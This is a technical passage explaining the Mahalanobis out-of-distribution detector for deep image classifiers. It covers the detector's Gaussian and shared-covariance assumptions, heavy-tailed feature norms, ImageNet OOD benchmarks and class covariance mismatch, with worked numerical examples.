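# Non-Gaussian deep features and corrections for Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detection

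## The Mahalanobis detector and its Gaussian assumptions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs of a different kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters a good deal for classifiers, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels and no label for "none of these". A network that sorts photographs by dog breed will assign a breed to a photograph of a teapot, often with high confidence. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cite several earlier results of this sort, some of them on images that no person could recognise as anything. A detector that flags such inputs gives the surrounding system other options. It can call in a human, move to a safe state or simply decline to answer, to take the examples that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) give in *In or Out?*

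Most detectors in practical use are post-hoc, which means engineers add them to a trained network without retraining it. The best networks are usually trained on very large datasets, some of them private, and Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that retraining these networks is seldom feasible.

The Mahalanobis detector is post-hoc and works on feature vectors. A deep network transforms an image layer by layer, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. The feature vector is the output of the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, and has 512 entries in some common networks and 1,024 in others. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of those entries, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For this to work, training has to place images of different classes in different regions of feature space, so each class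 forms a cloud of points. An input may be out-of-distribution if its feature vector lies far from every cloud.

The detector defines "far" using a distance that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls from their measurements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the features of deep classifiers.

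### Computing the score

Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an input $x$, with $d$ entries. Suppose there are $N$ training examples in $C$ classes, $N_c$ of them in class $c$. Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training data to find the mean feature vector of each class,

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i),$$

and another to find a single covariance matrix for all classes together,

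$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

The shared covariance (also called a tied covariance) is a $d \times d$ matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature around the class means, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. It is shared because the formula pools each example's deviation from its own class mean across all classes.

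For a new input $x$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D_c(x) = \bigl(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr), \qquad s(x) = \min_c D_c(x).$$

The detector rejects the input as OOD if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $T$. Papers often negate the score, so that a high value means a familiar input. The fit uses no OOD examples. Lee and colleagues also perturbed each input slightly and took a weighted sum of scores from several layers, but later work mostly uses the penultimate layer alone.

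The usual choice of $T$ lets through 95% of in-distribution test inputs. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that also get through, and lower is better. If the OOD test set has 10,000 images and 3,000 of them pass, FPR95 is 30%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than random guessing, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Authors disagree about which group counts as "positive", which affects FPR95 but not AUROC. The definition of FPR95 above follows Liang and colleagues, who call in-distribution inputs positive. If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR95 is instead the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD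 ones.

### Whitening, with an example

The inverse covariance in the formula can look opaque, but it amounts to a change of coordinates. Let $W = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the symmetric matrix whose square is $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. Then

$$D_c(x) = \bigl\lVert W\phi(x) - W\hat\mu_c \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by $W$ is called whitening. It makes the pooled deviations uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance in the new coordinates.

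Take two features and two classes with four training examples each. Class A has feature vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its mean is (0, 0). Class B has the same pattern moved ten units to the right, with mean (10, 0). Pooling the eight deviations gives

$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5 & -4\\ -4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

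The variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one, so each cloud is an ellipse three times as long as it is wide.

| Feature vector | Squared Euclidean distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 32 | 3.56 | 50.2 | 3.56 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 8 | 23.6 | 8 |

The point (4, 4) is twice as far from the centre of class A as (2, −2) in Euclidean distance, but its score is less than half as large because class members vary more in the direction of (4, 4). Whitening moves (4, 4) to (1.33, 1.33) and leaves (2, −2) unchanged.

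The squared Mahalanobis distance is $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $\hat\Sigma$ (its $i$-th eigenvalue) and $y_i$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along that direction. Directions in which the training data hardly vary therefore get very large weights. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the detector's power can come from these low-variance directions. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs. Classification accuracy was 94.1% using only the nine directions of largest variance and 20.5% using only the other 503. But the 503 were better for detection, with an AUROC of 94.05% compared with 88.09% for the nine and 93.92% for all 512 together.

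That result does not hold for every kind of OOD input. House numbers are far-OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles because they differ in both content and style. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found roughly the opposite for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the OOD images stood out along the 120 directions of largest variance. The many remaining directions added about the same amount to every input's score, which obscured the difference.

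Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring class, and subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to it from each $D_c(x)$. It then takes the minimum over classes as before. Directions in which the two fits nearly agree cancel out, and in this experiment AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%.

### The two assumptions

Nothing stops anyone from computing these distances on data of any shape. They have a clear probabilistic meaning, though, only under the model that Lee and colleagues adopted, which Müller and Hein split into two parts:

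- Assumption I: the feature vectors of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.
- Assumption II: the covariance matrix of that Gaussian is the same for all classes.

If both assumptions hold, the log-density of class $c$ at $\phi(x)$ is $-\tfrac12 D_c(x)$ plus a constant that is the same for every class. A larger distance then means a lower density, and equal distances mean equal densities, whichever class is nearest. If Assumption II fails, $\hat\Sigma$ is still the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, but it may not describe any of them. If Assumption I fails, two points at the same distance can have very different densities. Müller and Hein report violations of both assumptions in several strong image classifiers.

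The assumptions also imply a distribution for the scores of familiar inputs. Whitening turns a Gaussian feature vector, measured from its true class mean, into $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables. The squared distance is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. In the two-dimensional example, 95% of class members would fall within a squared distance of 5.99, and a detector with that threshold would accept (4, 4) and reject (2, −2). With 1,024 features, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is only about 45, so nearly all members of a class should lie in a thin shell, with the 95% point near 1,100. The score $s(x)$ can be slightly smaller than this, because the nearest mean is not always the true one, and real fits use estimated means and covariances.

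*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes the predicted chi-square distribution holds and sets its thresholds from that distribution's confidence levels. Image benchmarks instead set the threshold from actual in-distribution scores, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% however badly the Gaussian model fits. A poor fit still affects which familiar inputs the detector rejects and how many OOD inputs it accepts.

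Even if the Gaussian model fits perfectly, the minimum Mahalanobis distance doesn't fully capture the density of the training distribution, because that density is a sum over classes and the minimum distance uses only the nearest one. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore proposed a score that sums the class densities. The change made almost no difference with CIFAR-100 as the training set, where FPR95 was 57.03% for their score and 57.01% for the minimum distance. The two scores are close when the classes are well separated, because one term then dominates the sum.

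### From discriminant analysis to softmax, and back

Why would anyone expect the features of a neural network to be Gaussian? Lee and colleagues argued from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance $\Sigma$ and classifies by Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_c$ be the prior probability of class $c$ and $z$ a feature vector. The probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to

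$$\pi_c \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\right).$$

The first term in the exponent is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^{\top}z+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^{\top}z+b_k)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c .$$

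This has the same form as a softmax layer with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel and the forms would differ. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" class-wise Gaussians with a shared covariance.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax, but so do many other distributions, so a softmax does not imply Gaussian features. Suppose a single feature is a count that follows a Poisson distribution, with mean 1 in the first class and mean 4 in the second, and the classes are equally common. The odds in favour of the second class at count $z$ are $4^z e^{-3}$, whose logarithm is linear in $z$, so a softmax classifier is exactly right. Yet the feature is not Gaussian, and its variance is four times larger in the second class than in the first, so both assumptions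 fail. Two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 and means near 1.47 and 2.86 give the same odds. More generally, multiplying every class density by the same positive function of $z$, rescaling, and adjusting the priors to match leaves all the class probabilities unchanged.

The last layer's weights do not determine the covariance, even if the features are Gaussian. For any invertible covariance $\Sigma'$, setting the class means to $\Sigma' w_c$ and choosing priors that reproduce the biases gives the same classifier. The standard training loss depends on the features only through the class probabilities, so the loss itself does not favour a Gaussian shape.

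The term that cancels is the one a detector needs. Morteza and Li illustrate this with two one-dimensional Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. At $x = 6$, the softmax probability of the right-hand class differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion, although the point lies four standard deviations from the nearer mean. Softmax uses only how well the classes fit relative to one another, so it discards how badly they all fit. This is a good reason to measure distance in feature space rather than rely on the classifier's confidence, but it also means that the classifier's success is poor evidence about density.

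Lee and colleagues offered experimental support for their Gaussian assumptions. Assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the original softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 features showed ten clearly separate groups. These checks test whether the classes are separated, not the shape of each class's feature distribution. On a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the plain version of the detector had an FPR95 of 45.5%, against 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability. But Kamoi and Kobayashi, who call the shared covariance implausible, discarded the class labels, fitted one Gaussian to all the features, and got the same AUROC as the class-wise detector in that setting, 93.92%, so good detection there is not evidence that the class-wise model is right.

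### The ImageNet test sets

Much of the later evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised the tests, with 45,000 ImageNet validation images as the in-distribution test set and five OOD sets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still used the same five OOD sets.

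Two of the five OOD sets are near-OOD. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from the Open Images collection). ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is hard to rank OOD sets by semantic similarity to them, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, with the harder ones labelled near-OOD.

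Some of these sets contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used sets for objects from ImageNet-1K classes, such as a zebra in the Textures category "striped". They found such objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. A detector that correctly accepts these images gets a higher FPR95. On SSB-hard, an ideal detector that accepted 95% of the mislabelled images and rejected all the others would still have an FPR95 of about 40%. The contamination also distorts comparisons between methods. On four older sets, removing the mislabelled images lowered FPR95 more for the Mahalanobis detector than for the maximum softmax probability.

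NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is the same group's replacement. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any that was ambiguous or showed even part of an ImageNet object. Even their best combination of network and detector, a Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals (ImageNet has a sea lion class) and 84% of the doughnuts (it has a bagel class). They also supply 17 "unit tests", sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or grey frames, that any good detector should reject. The Mahalanobis detector failed several of these on at least 21 of the 26 networks they tried.

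The Mahalanobis detector's results on natural images depend just as heavily on the network. Müller and Hein compare two vision transformers on NINCO. The detector's FPR95 is 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 and 58.2% with a SwinV2-B, even though the SwinV2-B has higher ImageNet accuracy (87.1% versus 84.5%).

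## Heavy tails and uneven feature norms

Müller and Hein attribute much of the gap between ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-B to the feature norm, the Euclidean length of a feature vector. The norm is easy to check because it is a single number per image, and a Gaussian model predicts how much it should vary.

### What a Gaussian predicts

Suppose $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Rotating the axes to match the principal directions of $\Sigma$ changes no lengths, and in the rotated axes the coordinates are independent:

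$$z_i = m_i + \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,g_i, \qquad z_i^2 = m_i^2 + 2m_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,g_i + \lambda_i g_i^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, $m_i$ is the mean's coordinate in that direction, and $g_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The term in $g_i$ has mean 0 and variance $4m_i^2\lambda_i$. The term in $g_i^2$ has mean $\lambda_i$ and variance $2\lambda_i^2$. They are uncorrelated, because the third moment of a standard Gaussian is zero, so their variances add. Summing over directions gives

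$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\lVert z\rVert^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^{\top}\Sigma\mu .$$

Müller and Hein prove the same result and combine it with Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most $1/k^2$ of any distribution lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean. If the variance is small relative to the square of the mean, nearly all the norms must be close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$.

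If $d = 1024$, $\Sigma = I$ and $\mu = 0$, the squared norm follows the same chi-square distribution as the squared Mahalanobis distance, with mean 1,024 and standard deviation about 45. The norm is therefore close to 32. A small change in the squared norm changes the norm by about that amount divided by twice the norm, so the norm's standard deviation is about 45/64, or 0.7. About 90% of vectors have norms between 30.8 and 33.2. The norm varies this little because the independent variations in the 1,024 coordinates largely average out.

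The averaging fails when a few directions hold most of the variance. Suppose the total variance is still 1,024, but one direction holds 1,001 of it and the other 1,023 share the remaining 23 evenly. The squared norm still has mean 1,024, but its standard deviation is now about 1,416, and the middle 90% of norms run from about 5 to 62. The norms vary this much even though the data are exactly Gaussian and have 1,024 dimensions. With a zero mean, the relative spread of the squared norm depends on the ratio $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, a kind of effective number of directions. This ratio is 1,024 in the first example and barely more than 1 in the second.

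We therefore can't count a wide spread of norms as evidence against a Gaussian until we know what spread the fitted Gaussian would produce. Class means can also differ in length, which makes typical norms differ between classes even if the model is perfect. The simplest way to account for these effects is to simulate feature vectors for each class from a Gaussian with the fitted mean $\hat\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and compare their norms with the real ones.

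### Heavy tails and a random radius

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values occur more often than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Heavy tails are hard to see in a histogram because extreme values are rare and their bars are too short. A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows them more clearly. It plots the $k$-th smallest of $n$ observed values, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, on the vertical axis against the value below which a fraction $(k-\tfrac12)/n$ of a standard Gaussian lies. Gaussian data fall on the diagonal, while heavy tails bend the plot upwards at the right-hand end and downwards at the left.

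The standard example is Student's t-distribution. Here it is with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1:

| Share of values above the quantile | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.57 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 19.2 |

The Gaussian and the t-distribution are hard to tell apart over most of their range, and at the 5% level the t-distribution is the less extreme of the two. They differ far from the center, where Gaussian tails shrink like $e^{-x^2/2}$ and the tails of a t-distribution shrink only like a power of $x$. *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (2020) uses this slower decay to build a replacement for softmax that is less confident far from the training data.

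A t-distribution is a Gaussian whose variance is itself random, and this is a useful way to think about deep features. Let $g$ be a standard Gaussian vector and $R$ a positive random number independent of it, and set $z = Rg$. The direction of $z$ is the same as for a Gaussian, but each example also has its own overall scale. For a single coordinate,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i^4]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]^2} = 3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[R^4]}{\mathbb{E}[R^2]^2} \ge 3 .$$

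The left-hand side is the kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, which equals 3 for a Gaussian. The inequality is strict unless $R$ is constant, so any variation in scale across examples raises the kurtosis in every direction. If $R^2$ is distributed as $\nu$ divided by a chi-square variable with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, $z$ follows a multivariate t-distribution.

In high dimensions the norm of $g$ hardly varies, so the norm of $z$ is nearly $R\sqrt d$ and we can estimate $R$ almost directly from it. A single coordinate gives much less information about $R$. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.5 for half the examples and 1.5 for the rest. With 1,024 features, the norms form two separate groups, near 22.6 and 39.2, but the kurtosis of each coordinate is only 3.75 and its histogram looks roughly Gaussian.

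This may explain why Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the shape of deep features in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*. They examined each channel separately and found the features approximately Gaussian, apart from rare extreme values that they clipped before computing an OOD score. Plots of single channels can't show whether all the features of an image are large together. They also examined the whole training set rather than the distribution around each class mean.

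Heavy tails hurt detection because a minority of familiar images with large norms raise the threshold. With 1,024 features and a t-distribution of the kind in the table, the average squared Mahalanobis distance to the true class mean is still 1,024. But half of the class members fall below about 700, and the 95% point rises from about 1,100 under the Gaussian model to about 2,700. An OOD input at a squared distance of 1,500 would be an obvious outlier under the Gaussian model, about ten standard deviations above the mean, but it falls below the heavy-tailed model's threshold and is accepted.

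### The norms of real classifiers

Müller and Hein ran the simulation for the SwinV2-B, which has 1,024-dimensional features. The simulated norms stayed close to the mean for each class. The real norms of the training images varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. They found the same with other networks, including several ViT-B/16s trained differently, though the skew of the norm distribution differed between networks.

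The exception was the ViT-B/16 with the FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO. Its norms roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions. It was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and regularization (penalties and noise that discourage overfitting).

Müller and Hein found the same pattern in Q-Q plots. They subtracted the class mean from each training feature vector, projected the results onto three directions and scaled them by their standard deviation. The plots for the SwinV2-B and for DeiT3, another vision transformer, bent strongly away from the diagonal at the ends, while the augreg network's plot stayed close to it.

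Müller and Hein attribute the heavy tails to a failure of Assumption I, that each class is Gaussian, but their evidence does not fully isolate that assumption. Their Q-Q plots pool the deviations from all 1,000 classes, and if the classes have different variances, pooling produces heavy tails even when every class is perfectly Gaussian. The scale $R$ is then a property of the class instead of the image. The norms within a class are better evidence but still inconclusive, because even a Gaussian class would have more variable norms than the shared covariance predicts if its variance lay in a few directions of its own, as in the example with one dominant direction. The tests do establish that the full model, which is the one that matters for the detector and assumes Gaussian classes with one covariance, fits SwinV2-B badly and the augreg network fairly well. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz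 (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, likewise argue that variation in the norm can dominate the covariance estimate and make familiar and OOD scores overlap.

### How the norm affects the score

On the SwinV2-B, test images with larger feature norms get larger Mahalanobis scores, whether or not they are OOD. Müller and Hein found the same correlation for a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and for a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. The augreg network had no such correlation. They attribute the correlation to differences in average feature norm between classes.

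Some of it follows from the formula. Multiply a feature vector $\phi$ by a factor $\alpha$ and expand the squared distance to class $c$:

$$D_c(\alpha\phi) = \alpha^2\,\phi^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi \;-\; 2\alpha\,\phi^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c \;+\; \hat\mu_c^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c .$$

The middle term measures how well the vector lines up with the class mean. An OOD input often lines up poorly with every class mean, so the first term controls how the score changes with length. In an invented example, the middle term is zero, the first term is $1{,}225\,\alpha^2$ and the last term is 400. The vector then scores 1,625 at its original length, 5,300 at double the length and 706 at half the length. With the Gaussian threshold of about 1,100, the detector rejects the original vector and accepts the half-length one, although both point in the same direction. With the heavy-tailed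 threshold of about 2,700, it accepts both.

Müller and Hein carried out this experiment on the SwinV2-B. They multiplied the feature vectors of all the NINCO images by a common factor and left the ImageNet features alone:

| Factor applied to OOD features | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 58.2% |
| about 0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | 100% |

Almost any distance-based detector would reject vectors of twice the usual length, so the improvement from lengthening the vectors, which they call perhaps unexpected, is easy to explain. The results from shrinking the vectors are more damaging. At half length, the detector accepted every OOD image, even though shrinking a vector preserves its direction, which carries most of the information about what the image contains. At a factor of 0, all the images have the same feature vector, a list of zeros, and the detector accepts that too.

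The score of the zero vector is easy to write down. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the last term, so

$$s(0) = \min_c\; \hat\mu_c^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c ,$$

the squared length of the shortest class mean after whitening. The detector accepts the zero vector whenever this is at most $T$. One class out of a thousand is enough.

The detector can accept a feature vector at the origin because, in 1,024 dimensions, the training vectors lie far from their own class means. Their average squared distance in whitened coordinates is exactly $d$, whatever the shape of the distribution, because $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma) = d$. The detector accepts everything in a ball of radius $\sqrt T$ around each class mean, so these balls must be large to contain most of the training vectors. A threshold of 1,100 gives a radius of 33, and the ball then covers the origin for any class whose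 whitened mean has a norm below 33. Heavy tails make this more likely because they raise the threshold, and a threshold of 2,700 gives a radius of 52.

Rejecting scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high doesn't work as a remedy when the features are heavy-tailed. In the t-distribution example, about one familiar input in six has a squared distance below 400. The remedy would work if the features were Gaussian, because class members would lie in a thin shell and a squared distance of 400 would be just as suspicious as one of 1,650.

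The same reasoning explains the failures on simple synthetic images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call "unit tests". A plain black or single-colour image has no edges or textures for the network to respond to, so its activations are often weak and its feature vector short. Müller and Hein found that such images do have fairly small feature norms on most networks. They count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. By that standard, the Mahalanobis detector failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer. After they normalized the features, dividing each feature vector by its norm so that it had length 1, the detector failed none on any of the three, which is good evidence that short vectors caused the failures.

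### One checkpoint, two fine-tunings

The SwinV2-B and augreg networks differ in architecture and much else, so comparing them cannot show that norms are responsible for the difference in detection. Augreg and a network called augreg2 make a better comparison. Both are ViT-B/16s that start from the same checkpoint, pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the augreg recipe. They differ only in their fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, where augreg2 used a different learning rate and different augmentations. Augreg2 is a slightly more accurate classifier, at 85.1% against 84.5%.

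Its feature norms, however, vary widely across and within classes, its Q-Q plots have heavy tails, and without normalization the Mahalanobis detector does far worse on it. Müller and Hein report these values of FPR95, averaged over the five OOD sets:

| Detector | augreg | augreg2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 54.2% |
| ViM | 26.9% | 53.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 46.5% | 55.3% |
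| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 47.5% |

Maximum softmax probability also got worse, by about nine points, so augreg2 may be a somewhat poorer basis for OOD detection in general, but the Mahalanobis detector lost far more, 28.5 points. ViM's FPR95 doubled as well. ViM combines the class scores with a feature vector's distance from the main directions of the training data, and this distance grows in proportion to the vector's length. The nearest-neighbour detector, which scales all feature vectors to the same length before measuring how close an input is to individual training examples, improved. The directions of the augreg2 features evidently still separate familiar from OOD images, so their lengths are the most likely cause of the Mahalanobis detector's decline.

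This evidence comes from only one pair of networks, and fine-tuning may have changed other aspects of the features besides the norms. Müller and Hein do not know why the augreg recipe leads to such regular features. Augreg also does not guarantee good detection. A ViT-B/16 trained with the recipe on ImageNet-1K alone has an average FPR95 of 49.6%.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give broader evidence that training matters. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each trained on ImageNet with a different method. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the original network's 76.19%, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Some of those methods, such as blending or splicing pairs of training images, compressed the feature space and left more of the features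 inactive. In their experiments, detectors based on class scores deteriorated more than those based on feature geometry, the reverse of the result with augreg2, so modern training does not always harm the Mahalanobis detector most.

### Do OOD inputs have smaller norms?

Because norm and score are correlated, it matters which inputs have short feature vectors. For years, the usual view was that OOD inputs have smaller norms than in-distribution inputs. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes this as known, on the grounds that training forces the network to produce large norms for the training images, and builds a detector on it. Such detectors treat a small norm as a sign that an input is OOD, whereas the Mahalanobis detector, on networks like the SwinV2-B, in effect treats it as a sign that the input is in-distribution. If OOD inputs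 do have smaller norms, norm-based detectors will work, but the Mahalanobis detector will fail on those networks.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a theoretical explanation for the smaller norms of OOD features. They replace each weight that turns a feature vector into class scores with its sign, +1 or −1, which gives a cruder "hidden" classifier. If training has aligned the features with these signs, so that features with weight +1 for the correct class are active and those with weight −1 are zero, the hidden classifier's score for that class equals the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For example, a feature vector (2, 0, 3) with signs (+1, −1, +1) has a hidden class score of 5, which is also its L1 norm. The norm is then the hidden classifier's confidence, which should be lower on OOD inputs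 because classifiers tend to be less confident on them.

The norm equals the hidden class score only if the signs match. Otherwise, the norm is larger. For example, with the same features and two classes whose signs are (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), the hidden scores are −1 and 1, but the norm is still 5. An OOD image could therefore have a large norm and low confidence if it activates many features in a combination that isn't typical of any class. *Block Selection Method* includes a similar caveat that unfamiliar images can also activate a network's filters.

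Park and colleagues' experiments fit the theory on small images but hardly at all on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the L1 norm alone reached an AUROC of 92.40%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it reached 57.99%, not far above chance, with an FPR95 of 95.22%. They recommend dividing the L1 norm by the number of active features, which favors inputs with many features at zero. This raised the ImageNet AUROC to 92.32%, so nearly all of the detection there came from the number of active features rather than the norm itself.

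They also combined their score with SSD, a detector related to Mahalanobis that finds its clusters without class labels, by dividing the SSD distance by the modified norm. On ImageNet, this reduced SSD's average FPR95 from 42.92% to 27.51%. Dividing by a norm makes short vectors look more distant, which is the direction of correction suggested by the rescaling experiment, although the count of active features also contributes here.

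More recent measurements on CIFAR-10 support the older view, though the gap is modest. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) reports average norms of 6.25 for familiar images and 5.93 for OOD images on a ResNet-18. The gap is larger when norms are measured from the overall mean of the features instead of the origin. By that measure, near-OOD images had 84% of the average norm of the training images, and far-OOD images had 76%.

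On ImageNet, Müller and Hein found the reverse for natural images. The norms of NINCO images tended to be larger than those of ImageNet test images, on networks with and without extra pretraining. Only synthetic images, such as noise and plain frames, had consistently smaller norms. Müller and Hein suggest that the earlier results came from simple networks trained for a very long time. Park and colleagues' near-chance result on ImageNet is also at odds with the earlier results, since it means that the norms of familiar and OOD images overlapped almost completely.

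On the SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepts more than half of the NINCO images as in-distribution, even though their larger average feature norm should make them easier to detect. Müller and Hein observe that a large fraction of the NINCO images have comparatively small norms on this network, and these are the images that the detector accepts.

Architecture also affects how much feature norms vary. Many vision transformers apply layer normalization before the class scores, which rescales each feature vector to a standard spread. Abrahao's method trains a network to give OOD inputs smaller norms, but it brought no improvement on a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10. Abrahao attributes this partly to layer normalization erasing the variation in norm that the method relies on. Layer normalization doesn't always erase all of it, since the norms of DeiT3 and the SwinV2-B vary so much. Its last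 step multiplies each feature by its own learned factor, and some networks then average over the patches of the image. Both steps can make the norms unequal again.

Müller and Hein conclude that detectors based on the feature norm may need networks trained for that purpose. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) train such networks with normalized features, then compute the OOD score from the unnormalized ones.

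## Classes with different covariances

Assumption II, that all classes have the same covariance, can fail even when every class is exactly Gaussian. If some classes vary more than others, the shared covariance is too large for some of them and too small for others.

### One variance for two classes

In a one-feature example, two equally common Gaussian classes have means that lie far apart. The tight class has variance 1 and the wide class has variance 9, so the pooled variance is 5. Because the detector uses this variance for both classes, any threshold accepts inputs up to the same distance from either mean. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs overall requires a distance of about 4.93, or a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.87.

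| | Tight class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Accepted distance from the mean | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| The same distance in the class's own standard deviations | 4.93 | 1.64 |
| Members rejected | fewer than 1 in a million | 10% |

Nearly all the false alarms come from the wide class. About 7% of its members lie at least 5.5 units from the mean, yet a member at that distance scores 6.05 and is flagged as out-of-distribution. An out-of-distribution input 4 units from the tight class's mean scores 3.2 and is accepted, although only about one in 16,000 members of that class lies at least that far out.

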